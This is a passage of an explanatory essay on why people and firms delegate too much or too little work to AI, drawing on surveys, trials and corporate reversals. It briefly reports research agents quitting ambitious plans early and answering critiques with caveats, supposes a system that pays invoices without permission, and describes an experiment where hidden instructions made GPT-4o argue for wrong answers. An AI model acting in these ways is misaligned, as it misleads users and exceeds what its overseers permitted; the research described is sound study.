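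| What the employer did | Workers who had ever used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% among workers whose employers had no initiative, 18% among those who were only encouraged to use chatbots, and 28% among those who were also given chatbots and training. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), compared workers whose employers encouraged use with everyone else. It found that 83% of encouraged workers had used a chatbot, against 47% of the others, and 21% used one daily, against 8%. The 47% and 8% are slightly higher than the later analysis's figures for workers with no employer initiative because "everyone else" included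 people whose employers provided chatbots or training without encouraging their use.

ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot throughout, so differences in AI capability are unlikely to explain such large gaps. But employers did not choose their policies at random, and Humlum and Vestergaard treat the comparison as descriptive. A firm may encourage AI because its staff are already enthusiastic. The pattern held when they controlled for firm characteristics and each worker's mix of tasks, and when they used co-workers' accounts of the employer's policy. These checks make the pattern more credible, but they cannot rule out differences in enthusiasm that the survey did not measure. The figures also measure how many workers adopted AI rather than how much of their work they handed to it.

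Employer encouragement may also help people get more out of the same model. Encouraged users reported larger time savings and better work, and if they were right, some of their extra use reflects better results. But encouragement also brings in people who have less to gain, and Humlum and Vestergaard do not try to separate the two effects.

Changing workers' beliefs about AI did much less. In an experiment in the earlier survey, Humlum and Vestergaard told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them, according to Chicago Booth, Humlum's business school. The workers raised their own estimates but were no more likely to start using it. Even among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, 50% to 60% did not intend to use it. The results suggested that employers' policies were a barrier.

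A newer Danish study, Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), suggests the difference has persisted. Two in three employees whose manager actively encourages them to use AI do so daily, while three in five of those who get no encouragement never use it. Managers may give the most encouragement to staff whose work suits AI, so encouragement probably explains only part of this gap.

### Usage targets, leaderboards and budget cuts

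Some employers required or rewarded AI use. The Irish Times reports that the e-commerce company Shopify built AI use into performance reviews in 2025 and required teams that wanted more staff to show why AI could not do the work. Microsoft made AI use mandatory for its developers. By February 2026, the consultancy Accenture was tying senior employees' promotion prospects to their use of its AI tools. Shoosmiths, a London-based law firm, offered its staff a shared £1 million bonus if they entered a million Copilot prompts in a year. A prompt to correct a comma would have counted as much towards that target as one to summarise a contract.

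Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and began ranking employees by the tokens they used. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon* cites a Financial Times report that some employees used an internal tool to raise their scores by automating unnecessary tasks. Officially, the numbers did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them. Amazon later took the leaderboards down, and a senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

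At Meta, according to IBTimes UK, an employee built a dashboard ranking the company's 250 biggest AI users, and some people reportedly left agents running for hours to use more tokens. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Much of that may have been useful work, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. Usage targets distort the delegated share because employees give AI work they would have done better themselves, as well as work nobody needed. The unneeded work raises the share even if people still do all their old tasks by hand.

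The bills soon led companies to reverse course and limit AI spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month, soon after one of its executives said the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost. According to Constantin, AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding tool. Most of the organisations SemiAnalysis spoke to now have AI budgets. IBTimes UK reports monthly caps ranging from $250 per employee at some companies to about $2,000 at Workday and Stripe.

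These caps can reduce the share of work delegated to AI even though the models are as capable as before. They can also leave it unchanged, if employees switch to cheaper models or stop running agents for show. Meta and Uber are also unusual. SemiAnalysis points out that a few very large customers account for a disproportionate share of AI spending, and that the median company spends far less.

### So-so automation

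The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's AI system makes exactly as many errors as its bookkeepers on every job. The manager then only has to compare the $60 that a bookkeeper costs with the cost of running and checking the system. If that cost falls from $61 to $59, the share of work she delegates rises from 0 to 100%.

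The change saves the firm $100 a month, while its bookkeepers lose work worth $6,000. This imbalance worries Acemoglu and Restrepo. When automation is much more productive than the people it replaces, the gains can create demand for labour elsewhere. So-so automation displaces workers and produces very little extra to make up for it, though the delegated share would be 100% in either case.

So-so jobs also occur where AI saves money overall. When the manager in the original example delegated 40% of the jobs, she saved $40 on the most reliable ones and almost nothing on those just above her cut-off. A count of delegated jobs gives them all equal weight.

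### When computing power earns more elsewhere

The opposite can happen when computing power is scarce. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $60 for a certain kind of job, and the AI system gets 95% of those jobs right. Errors cost an average of $10 a job and checking costs $15, so it is worth paying up to $35 to run the system instead. Running it costs the supplier only $5. But the supplier will sell the same computing time to a software company if that company offers $50 and there aren't enough chips for both customers. The bookkeepers then keep the work, although the AI system could do it well and for less than they cost.

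Epoch AI's *Our latest work* suggests that such conditions exist, since its November 2026 overview of AI chips describes demand as still outstripping supply. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. These figures cover the whole industry, so they do not show which tasks have lost out, or whether a typical firm would delegate a much larger share of its work if chips were plentiful.

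### How much price affects use

The best evidence that price matters little comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report. Its researchers examined a million August 2025 records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software and pay by the token. More expensive tasks were generally more common. Computing and mathematical tasks, for instance, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. Among tasks in the same broad occupational group, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, after adjusting for how people work with Claude on each task. By that estimate, making a task 10% cheaper would increase its use by only about 3%. Anthropic concluded that cost matters much less than what the model can do, how easy it is to deploy and how much the work is worth.

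This supports people who treat use as a sign of capability, and it fits the bookkeeping example, in which the cost of running the system is a small part of the decision. But comparing tasks cannot show how use would change if prices did. Suppose a company pays $1 in tokens to have Claude fix a software fault, which saves $50 of an engineer's time, and 10 cents to have it write a sales email, which saves 15 cents. The company may well use Claude more for the expensive task. If all prices doubled, it would keep fixing faults but stop writing the emails, because each would cost 20 cents and save only 15. Anthropic's adjustments do not include the value of each task, which explains the company's choices in this example.

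Another problem is that the measure of use, each task's share of the total, does not show changes in overall use. If every price halved and businesses used Claude twice as much for every task, each task's share would stay the same and the calculation would show no response to price. The comparison also leaves out tasks that were too expensive for anyone to try. Anthropic notes that it did not study whether overall use of Claude responds to competitors' prices.

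The spending caps of 2026 suggest that some companies do respond when the total bill is large enough, though they were reacting to higher volumes as well as to prices. Tracking the use of one model through a price change would be more informative. Two Gemini 4 models could be tracked this way, because Google scheduled their prices to double on 1 December 2026. Willison lists the increase as from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. If customers give those models less work afterwards, it will not be because the models have become less capable.

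## Work handed over before AI is competent to do it

Low prices, convenient buttons and usage targets can all lead people to give work to an AI system that does it badly. *Over-delegation* means handing over tasks on which the system's true reliability is too low to make delegation worthwhile. In the bookkeeping example, the bookkeeper cost $60, the AI system $20 and an error $200, so the tolerated error rate was 20%. The manager over-delegates if the system's true error rate on that kind of job is higher than that.

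A costly error does not prove that a user delegated too much to an AI system. If the system gets 5% of supplier statements wrong and one of those errors costs her firm $200, the gamble was still reasonable, and she should delegate the next statement too. It can also be reasonable to try the system on work where nobody knows its reliability. Suppose she gives it ten payroll jobs and it gets half of them wrong, so that the ten cost $120 each on average instead of $60. The firm loses $600, which may be a reasonable amount to spend to learn how reliable the system is at payroll, as long as she then stops giving it that work.

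A manager may knowingly accept a high error rate because the mistakes cost little, so such a rate does not prove that too much work has been handed to AI. If a mistake in a rough internal forecast costs only $100, an error rate of up to 40% is tolerable. A system that gets 30% of forecasts wrong then costs an average of $50 per forecast, including its mistakes, which is still less than a bookkeeper.

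The tolerated error rate also depends on when someone finds the error. If a check catches every mistake before the work leaves the office, each mistake costs only the $60 needed to redo the job by hand, and the tolerated rate is 67%. The rate for a tax return is 0.2%, because errors are found late and cost far more. The cost of an error here includes losses to clients and the public, so a firm can hand too much work to AI and still profit.

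### How people come to delegate too much

A bookkeeper who does not understand a tax rule often leaves signs of it, such as a blank field or a question in the margin. A language model can produce an equally tidy return whether or not it has applied the rule correctly. Readers can mistake that tidiness for accuracy, much as longer explanations raised people's confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. In Sonar's survey of developers, 61% said that AI often produces code that looks right but is unreliable, according to the Japanese trade outlet @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026).

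People can also stop checking too soon after a run of successes. Suppose the system prepares 50 tax returns in a row without an error. Even if it gets 1% of returns wrong, five times the tolerated rate, the chance of such a run is about 60%. The manager would need about 1,500 correct returns in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.2%. If she checks fewer returns after the first 50, she will also find fewer errors, and the system will seem to have improved. With a true error rate of 10%, for example, she would find about ten errors by checking all of 100 jobs, but only about two by checking 20 of them.

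Other firms' choices can be just as misleading. Suppose an AI system is not worth using, and each firm in an industry runs a private trial that is right two times in three. Firms decide one after another, and each sees what earlier firms chose but not how it turned out. If the first two firms get misleading trials and adopt the system, the third will adopt it even if its own trial goes badly, because two apparent successes outweigh one failure. Every later firm will do the same, so a hundred adoptions may reflect the evidence of only two trials. Economists call this an information cascade. If firms start out thinking the system equally likely to be good or bad, and follow their own trial when the evidence is tied, there is a one-in-five chance that the whole industry ends up adopting the system.

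Some people use AI because their competitors do, without judging the quality of its work. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), finds coding with AI less fulfilling. His manager does not push him to use it, but he feels he will be "left behind" if he does not keep up with the industry.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

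People can misjudge a tool even after using it for weeks on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 programmers in the trial had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

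Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They probably missed the slowdown because they did each task only once. A developer who spent two hours on a task with AI wouldn't know that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it.

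In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were free to. However, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The 84% figure alone could look like an endorsement from highly experienced programmers.

Measured by time, this was over-delegation. But some of the developers said working with AI took less effort, and they may consider that worth some extra time. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising the results to smaller or less familiar projects, where AI might well have saved time.

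The 19% figure is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

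The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time saving is larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, reaches a 20% speedup by deliberately choosing high values for what the experiment missed, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

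Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence that it helps them, because those in the first trial also believed, mistakenly, that it was saving them time. Still, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, partly based on conversations with participants. If so, a developer who used AI on every task throughout may have delegated too much in early 2025 and a sensible amount a year later, even though her delegated share was 100% in both years.

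Developers still say that AI makes them faster. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the software company JetBrains, says that 76% of regular AI users find they code faster, while 58% of developers spend more time reviewing AI output. Both answers could be accurate, but to know whether they had saved time overall, respondents would have to subtract the extra reviewing time from the time saved on coding. METR (2026) warns in a report on its own survey of AI users that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

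### People who followed wrong answers

Participants in another set of experiments lost accuracy rather than time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

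Some participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o model inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants chose whether to ask it and what to answer. The table shows how often they answered correctly in the first experiment (359 participants) and the third (450 participants).

| Experiment | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
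|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on 54% of the questions where it was right and followed its answer 93% of the time. They consulted it on 53% of the questions where it was wrong and followed its answer 80% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives a delegated share of about 50% when the AI was always right and about 42% when it was always wrong. This 8-point difference is very small, given that the gap in competence was as large as possible. Participants could not know before they asked whether the answer would be right, but they could reject it afterwards.

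Access to AI also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

It is less clear that participants over-delegated overall. They got about 51% of the questions right with AI, averaged over its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% without it, so using it helped slightly even though it was wrong half the time. Their mistake was to accept particular answers that they might have recognised as wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They suggest that fluent, confident output encourages it, though they did not test fluency separately.

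In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, but still followed more than half of them. They got 63% of questions right with AI and 64% on the question they had to answer without it, so the AI no longer helped on average. Because these participants got both pay and feedback, the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

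Shaw and Nave chose trick questions and planted the AI's errors, so their experiments measure how people react to an AI's mistakes but can't show how often it makes them. Participants also had no particular reason to expect a well-known assistant to be wrong half the time.

### Use that rises while trust falls

Programmers have come to use AI more while trusting it less, which suggests that blind trust is not the only cause of over-delegation. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) reports on the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Between 2024 and 2025, the proportion of respondents who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the proportion who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%.

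Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that AI use is close to saturation and that nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can verify its work. Only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. Respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out.

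This pattern could be healthy. A programmer who distrusts AI in general may still give it a small function, because she can run the result and see at once whether it works. Heavier use also exposes her to more errors, so her trust may be falling because she is judging the system's reliability more accurately.

In the Sonar survey, 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's records). People can therefore hand over too much work even when they know the system is unreliable, perhaps because they are short of time or because somebody else will deal with the consequences. Since they already distrust the system, teaching them to be more sceptical would not help much.

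Among Sonar's respondents, 88% used AI for prototypes, where skipping a check may be reasonable if the code will be thrown away, but 58% also used it for mission-critical services. The published figures do not show whether the same people skipped checks on critical code. Sonar also profits from concern about unchecked code.

### Finished engineering, rejected research

An AI system can do most steps of a project competently and still fail at the project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version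 as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author wrote that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded too quickly that no useful signal existed.

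The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after about five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool did not accept a draft in any of fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

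The share of work delegated would have been close to 100% if counted by steps and zero if counted by publishable papers. Even specialists did not know in advance which parts the agents could do. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

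Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when it was run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Handing an agent a whole research question could still be a sensible gamble. Suppose an attempt costs $8,000, including expert review, and the researchers would otherwise spend $80,000 of their own time on the question. If they can recognise a bad paper and then do the work themselves, the attempt saves money on average if it has more than a 10% chance of success. The calculation changes if nobody competent reads the paper before others rely on it.

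### Three reversals in organisations

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied as with human staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which lowered quality. Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again.

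The two-thirds figure was the share of chats the assistant answered, regardless of how good its answers were. Klarna kept using the assistant, and later in 2025 it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 agents. Klarna had over-delegated if the poorer service cost it more than the assistant saved, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the mistake came to light much sooner. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant factors.

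The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which is a different mistake from misjudging how well the bot answered calls. Counting the calls the bot handled would not have revealed the problem. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week but the total rises by 3,000, the bot's share goes up and the staff still have 1,000 more calls to answer than before.

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte used generative AI in preparing its report, which the government published in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book falsely attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors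 in August. In October, the government published a corrected version that disclosed the use of AI, and Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

The errors passed both Deloitte's review and the government's before Rudge, an outsider, found them weeks after publication. An adoption survey taken before then would have recorded a large firm using AI in paid professional work. If Deloitte had measured the share of references that AI produced, the invented ones would have raised it. Rudge could find them only because the report was public and he knew the field. If the client had been a private company that kept the report to itself, the errors might never have been found.

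These three cases are well known because they went wrong in public, so they cannot show how common over-delegation is.

### Whether competition corrects the mistake

Competition ought to limit over-delegation, because a firm that delegates badly will have higher costs or produce worse work, and its customers can leave. Commonwealth Bank's reversal supports this view. Staff noticed the calls piling up, the bank had to pay overtime, and the union had a strong reason to object. The problem was obvious within weeks, and the bank bore much of the cost of its own decision.

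The developers in the first METR trial lost their own working time when AI slowed them down, yet they did not notice the slowdown. They could see how long each task took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. A firm in the same position would see its costs rise without knowing that AI was the reason, and it might respond by asking its staff to use AI more.

When errors surface late, competition can reward over-delegation for years. Suppose the bookkeeping firm gives all its tax returns, ten a month, to a system that gets 5% of them wrong. Over two years, the firm saves $40 on each return, or $9,600 in total, but files about 12 wrong returns that will eventually cost $20,000 each, or $240,000. Until the first error is discovered, the firm's accounts show only the savings. It can use these to take clients from a more careful rival by charging less, which raises the delegated share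 across the trade.

If clients bear most of the loss, the firm may keep delegating even after the errors are discovered. Suppose it has to pay only $500 of each $20,000 loss. Errors then cost it an average of $25 per return, so it still gains $15 by delegating, while its clients lose an average of $975. Clients would go elsewhere if they knew this, but a client with one wrong return cannot tell whether the system is unreliable or the error was bad luck. A regulator or insurer that saw hundreds of returns could tell, and could make the firm pay.

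Customers also need a better firm to switch to. If most firms have copied one another and use the same system, a client who leaves one over a wrong tax return may get the same error from the next.

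## Work kept from AI that could do it

*Under-delegation*, the opposite of over-delegation, is the mistake of keeping tasks from AI that it could do well enough to make delegating them worthwhile. If the manager in the bookkeeping example underrates the system by 5 points, she delegates 30 jobs instead of 40 and saves the firm $750 a month instead of $800. Overrating the system by 5 points would also reduce the savings by $50 a month.

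Delegating too much is easier to spot in the firm's records than delegating too little, because the error rate on delegated jobs rises and somebody may eventually complain. If she delegates too little, the error rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, which looks like good management. The firm is $50 worse off, but its accounts don't list money it could have saved, so most evidence of under-delegation is indirect.

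### Four reasons for keeping work back

People still do some tasks because the law reserves those tasks for them. A doctor may let an AI system draft a repeat prescription, but the law generally requires a licensed person to authorise it. The share of authorisations handed to AI is then zero, whether the system would get all of them right or only half.

Even where the law allows delegation, liability can keep work from AI. Suppose an AI system and a firm's bookkeepers each get 10% of a certain kind of job wrong, and each error costs $1,000. The AI system costs $20 a job and a bookkeeper $60, so delegating would save $40 a job. But if the firm's insurance covers only the bookkeepers' errors, the AI system's errors add an average of $100 a job, bringing its cost to $120, and the manager leaves the work with her staff.

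A manager may also have good reason to distrust how a capable system behaves. If it enters invoices perfectly but occasionally pays one without permission, the expected damage may outweigh the saving. Withholding the work is then the right decision, so it isn't under-delegation in the strict sense. It still lowers the share of work handed to AI, even though the system can do the work.

Other work stays with people out of habit or unwarranted aversion. A manager who gave up on AI in 2023, after a chatbot invented a supplier, may never have tried a newer system. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, many workers who expected ChatGPT to save them a lot of time still did not intend to use it, though their employers' rules may have stopped some of them.

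The share of work handed to AI looks the same in all these cases, but different changes would raise it. The prescriptions could be handed over if the law changed, the insured jobs under a new insurance policy, and the invoices to a better-behaved system. The manager who gave up in 2023 may only need to see a demonstration.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that AI agents could handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls this gap a *deployment overhang*. The study covers millions of interactions with Claude, some through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and some through other businesses' software.

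Its main measure is the length of a "turn", which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Turn length grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that if this growth had depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each new model. The smoothness is good evidence that something else also contributed, such as growing trust or more ambitious projects. It is weaker evidence of unused capability, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, in which case a sudden gain in capability would produce a gradual rise in turn length.

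From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work, and that new users had changed the mix, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, even if existing users work as before. Suppose 2,000 of a million turns last more than 45 minutes, so the one-in-a-thousand length is above 45 minutes. If newcomers add a million short turns, it drops to 45 minutes.

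In Anthropic's data, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts these figures but warns that they are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and it comes from tests with no human interaction or real consequences. Turn length is how long Claude runs before stopping. If Claude finishes a job in 20 minutes that would take a person five hours, the turn lasts 20 minutes and no capability has gone unused.

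The study also looked at how users supervise the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes both increases to users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. Users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one.

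Some of the rise in automatic approval may be because of which users stayed. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged nearly five a day. People who disliked working with an agent had probably stopped long before reaching that number. Anthropic also points out that some users may simply have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

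Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also counts this as evidence of an overhang. A simpler explanation is that Claude improved and needed less help.

Users' caution is only one reason turns are short. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which cannot show a gap between what an agent could do alone and what people let it do.

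### Power users and typical users

OpenAI calls a similar gap a *capability overhang*, but defined it in two ways in January 2026. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. A company that used AI for everything but gained nothing from it would have closed only the first gap.

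The first document's main finding is that a power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as the median user on the same Plus plan. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer. Power users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many in total as the typical Plus user.

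This comparison uses heavy users as a guide to what AI can do. OpenAI admits this is an imperfect proxy, because it does not measure the limit of the tools' capability. The ratio would still be seven if everyone doubled their use, or if a much better model arrived and everyone carried on as before. It is also a poor measure of whether light users are missing out. A student working through physics problems will use more reasoning tokens than someone asking for recipes, who may already be getting all the help they need.

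The German technology site heise online raises a similar objection in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*. OpenAI had reported that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used its data-analysis tool, and heise online responded that these people might have no data to analyse. It added that OpenAI's figures do not show that heavier use makes anyone more productive.

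Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used thinking capabilities the most on average, ahead of subscribers in many richer countries. OpenAI notes that $20 a month is a larger part of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually keen users.

In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, complains that employees give AI tasks that are either too small, such as simple searches, or too big, such as billion-dollar problems. Only the small tasks suggest that employees are giving AI less work than it could do. An employee who expects a chatbot to solve a billion-dollar problem is giving it too much, and would have to give it less to match what it can do.

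### Tasks that AI could speed up

In a 2026 paper on the labour market, the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared what AI could theoretically do in each occupation with what people use Claude for. To estimate what AI could do, they used 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model, alone or with additional software, could make a task at least twice as fast. This measure was 94% for computer and mathematical occupations.

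Their measure of actual use, *observed exposure*, was only 33% for the same occupations. It counts tasks that are theoretically feasible and appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The economists then weight tasks by the time workers spend on them.

Much of the 61-point gap may have causes other than under-delegation. A programmer who gives a task to OpenAI's Codex adds nothing to observed exposure, because the data cover only Claude. If people used Claude for every feasible task, but only as an assistant, observed exposure would be half of what full automation would give. The theoretical ratings also set a low bar, since a model that drafts a contract may halve a lawyer's working time without being able to finish the contract reliably.

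But the ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. Newer models may be able to do tasks that Eloundou and colleagues considered out of reach, in which case the theoretical share is too low.

One of the paper's examples is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues rated this as a task a language model could speed up by itself, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The paper lists model limitations, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks as possible reasons for such gaps, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

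Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the products they say people underuse, and some critics suspect that talk of an overhang is an excuse for capability that AI lacks. But Anthropic has published evidence that people already give AI important work. It let three outside research groups each analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May (Anthropic, 2026). Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

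This finding is about the share of conversations that are consequential, which can be high even when people keep most of their consequential work. If a lawyer asked Claude about ten important cases and handled ninety without it, all ten conversations would be consequential, but she would have delegated only 10% of her important cases. The classifications also came from Claude, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check them.

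### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Experiments on unwarranted distrust seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as using business students' applications to predict how well they had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on human forecasts or on those of a more accurate statistical model. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

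In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to make an estimate, then gave them advice and let them revise it. Someone who guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway towards the advice. Participants generally moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

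Both results can be true because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how well it performed. People may start out favouring an algorithm and then judge its errors more harshly than a person's. They would then use it less as they gained experience, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

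Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's estimate less strongly when the alternative was their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experts may therefore be especially likely to give AI too little of the work in their own field, and they are the people employers usually ask whether AI is good enough.

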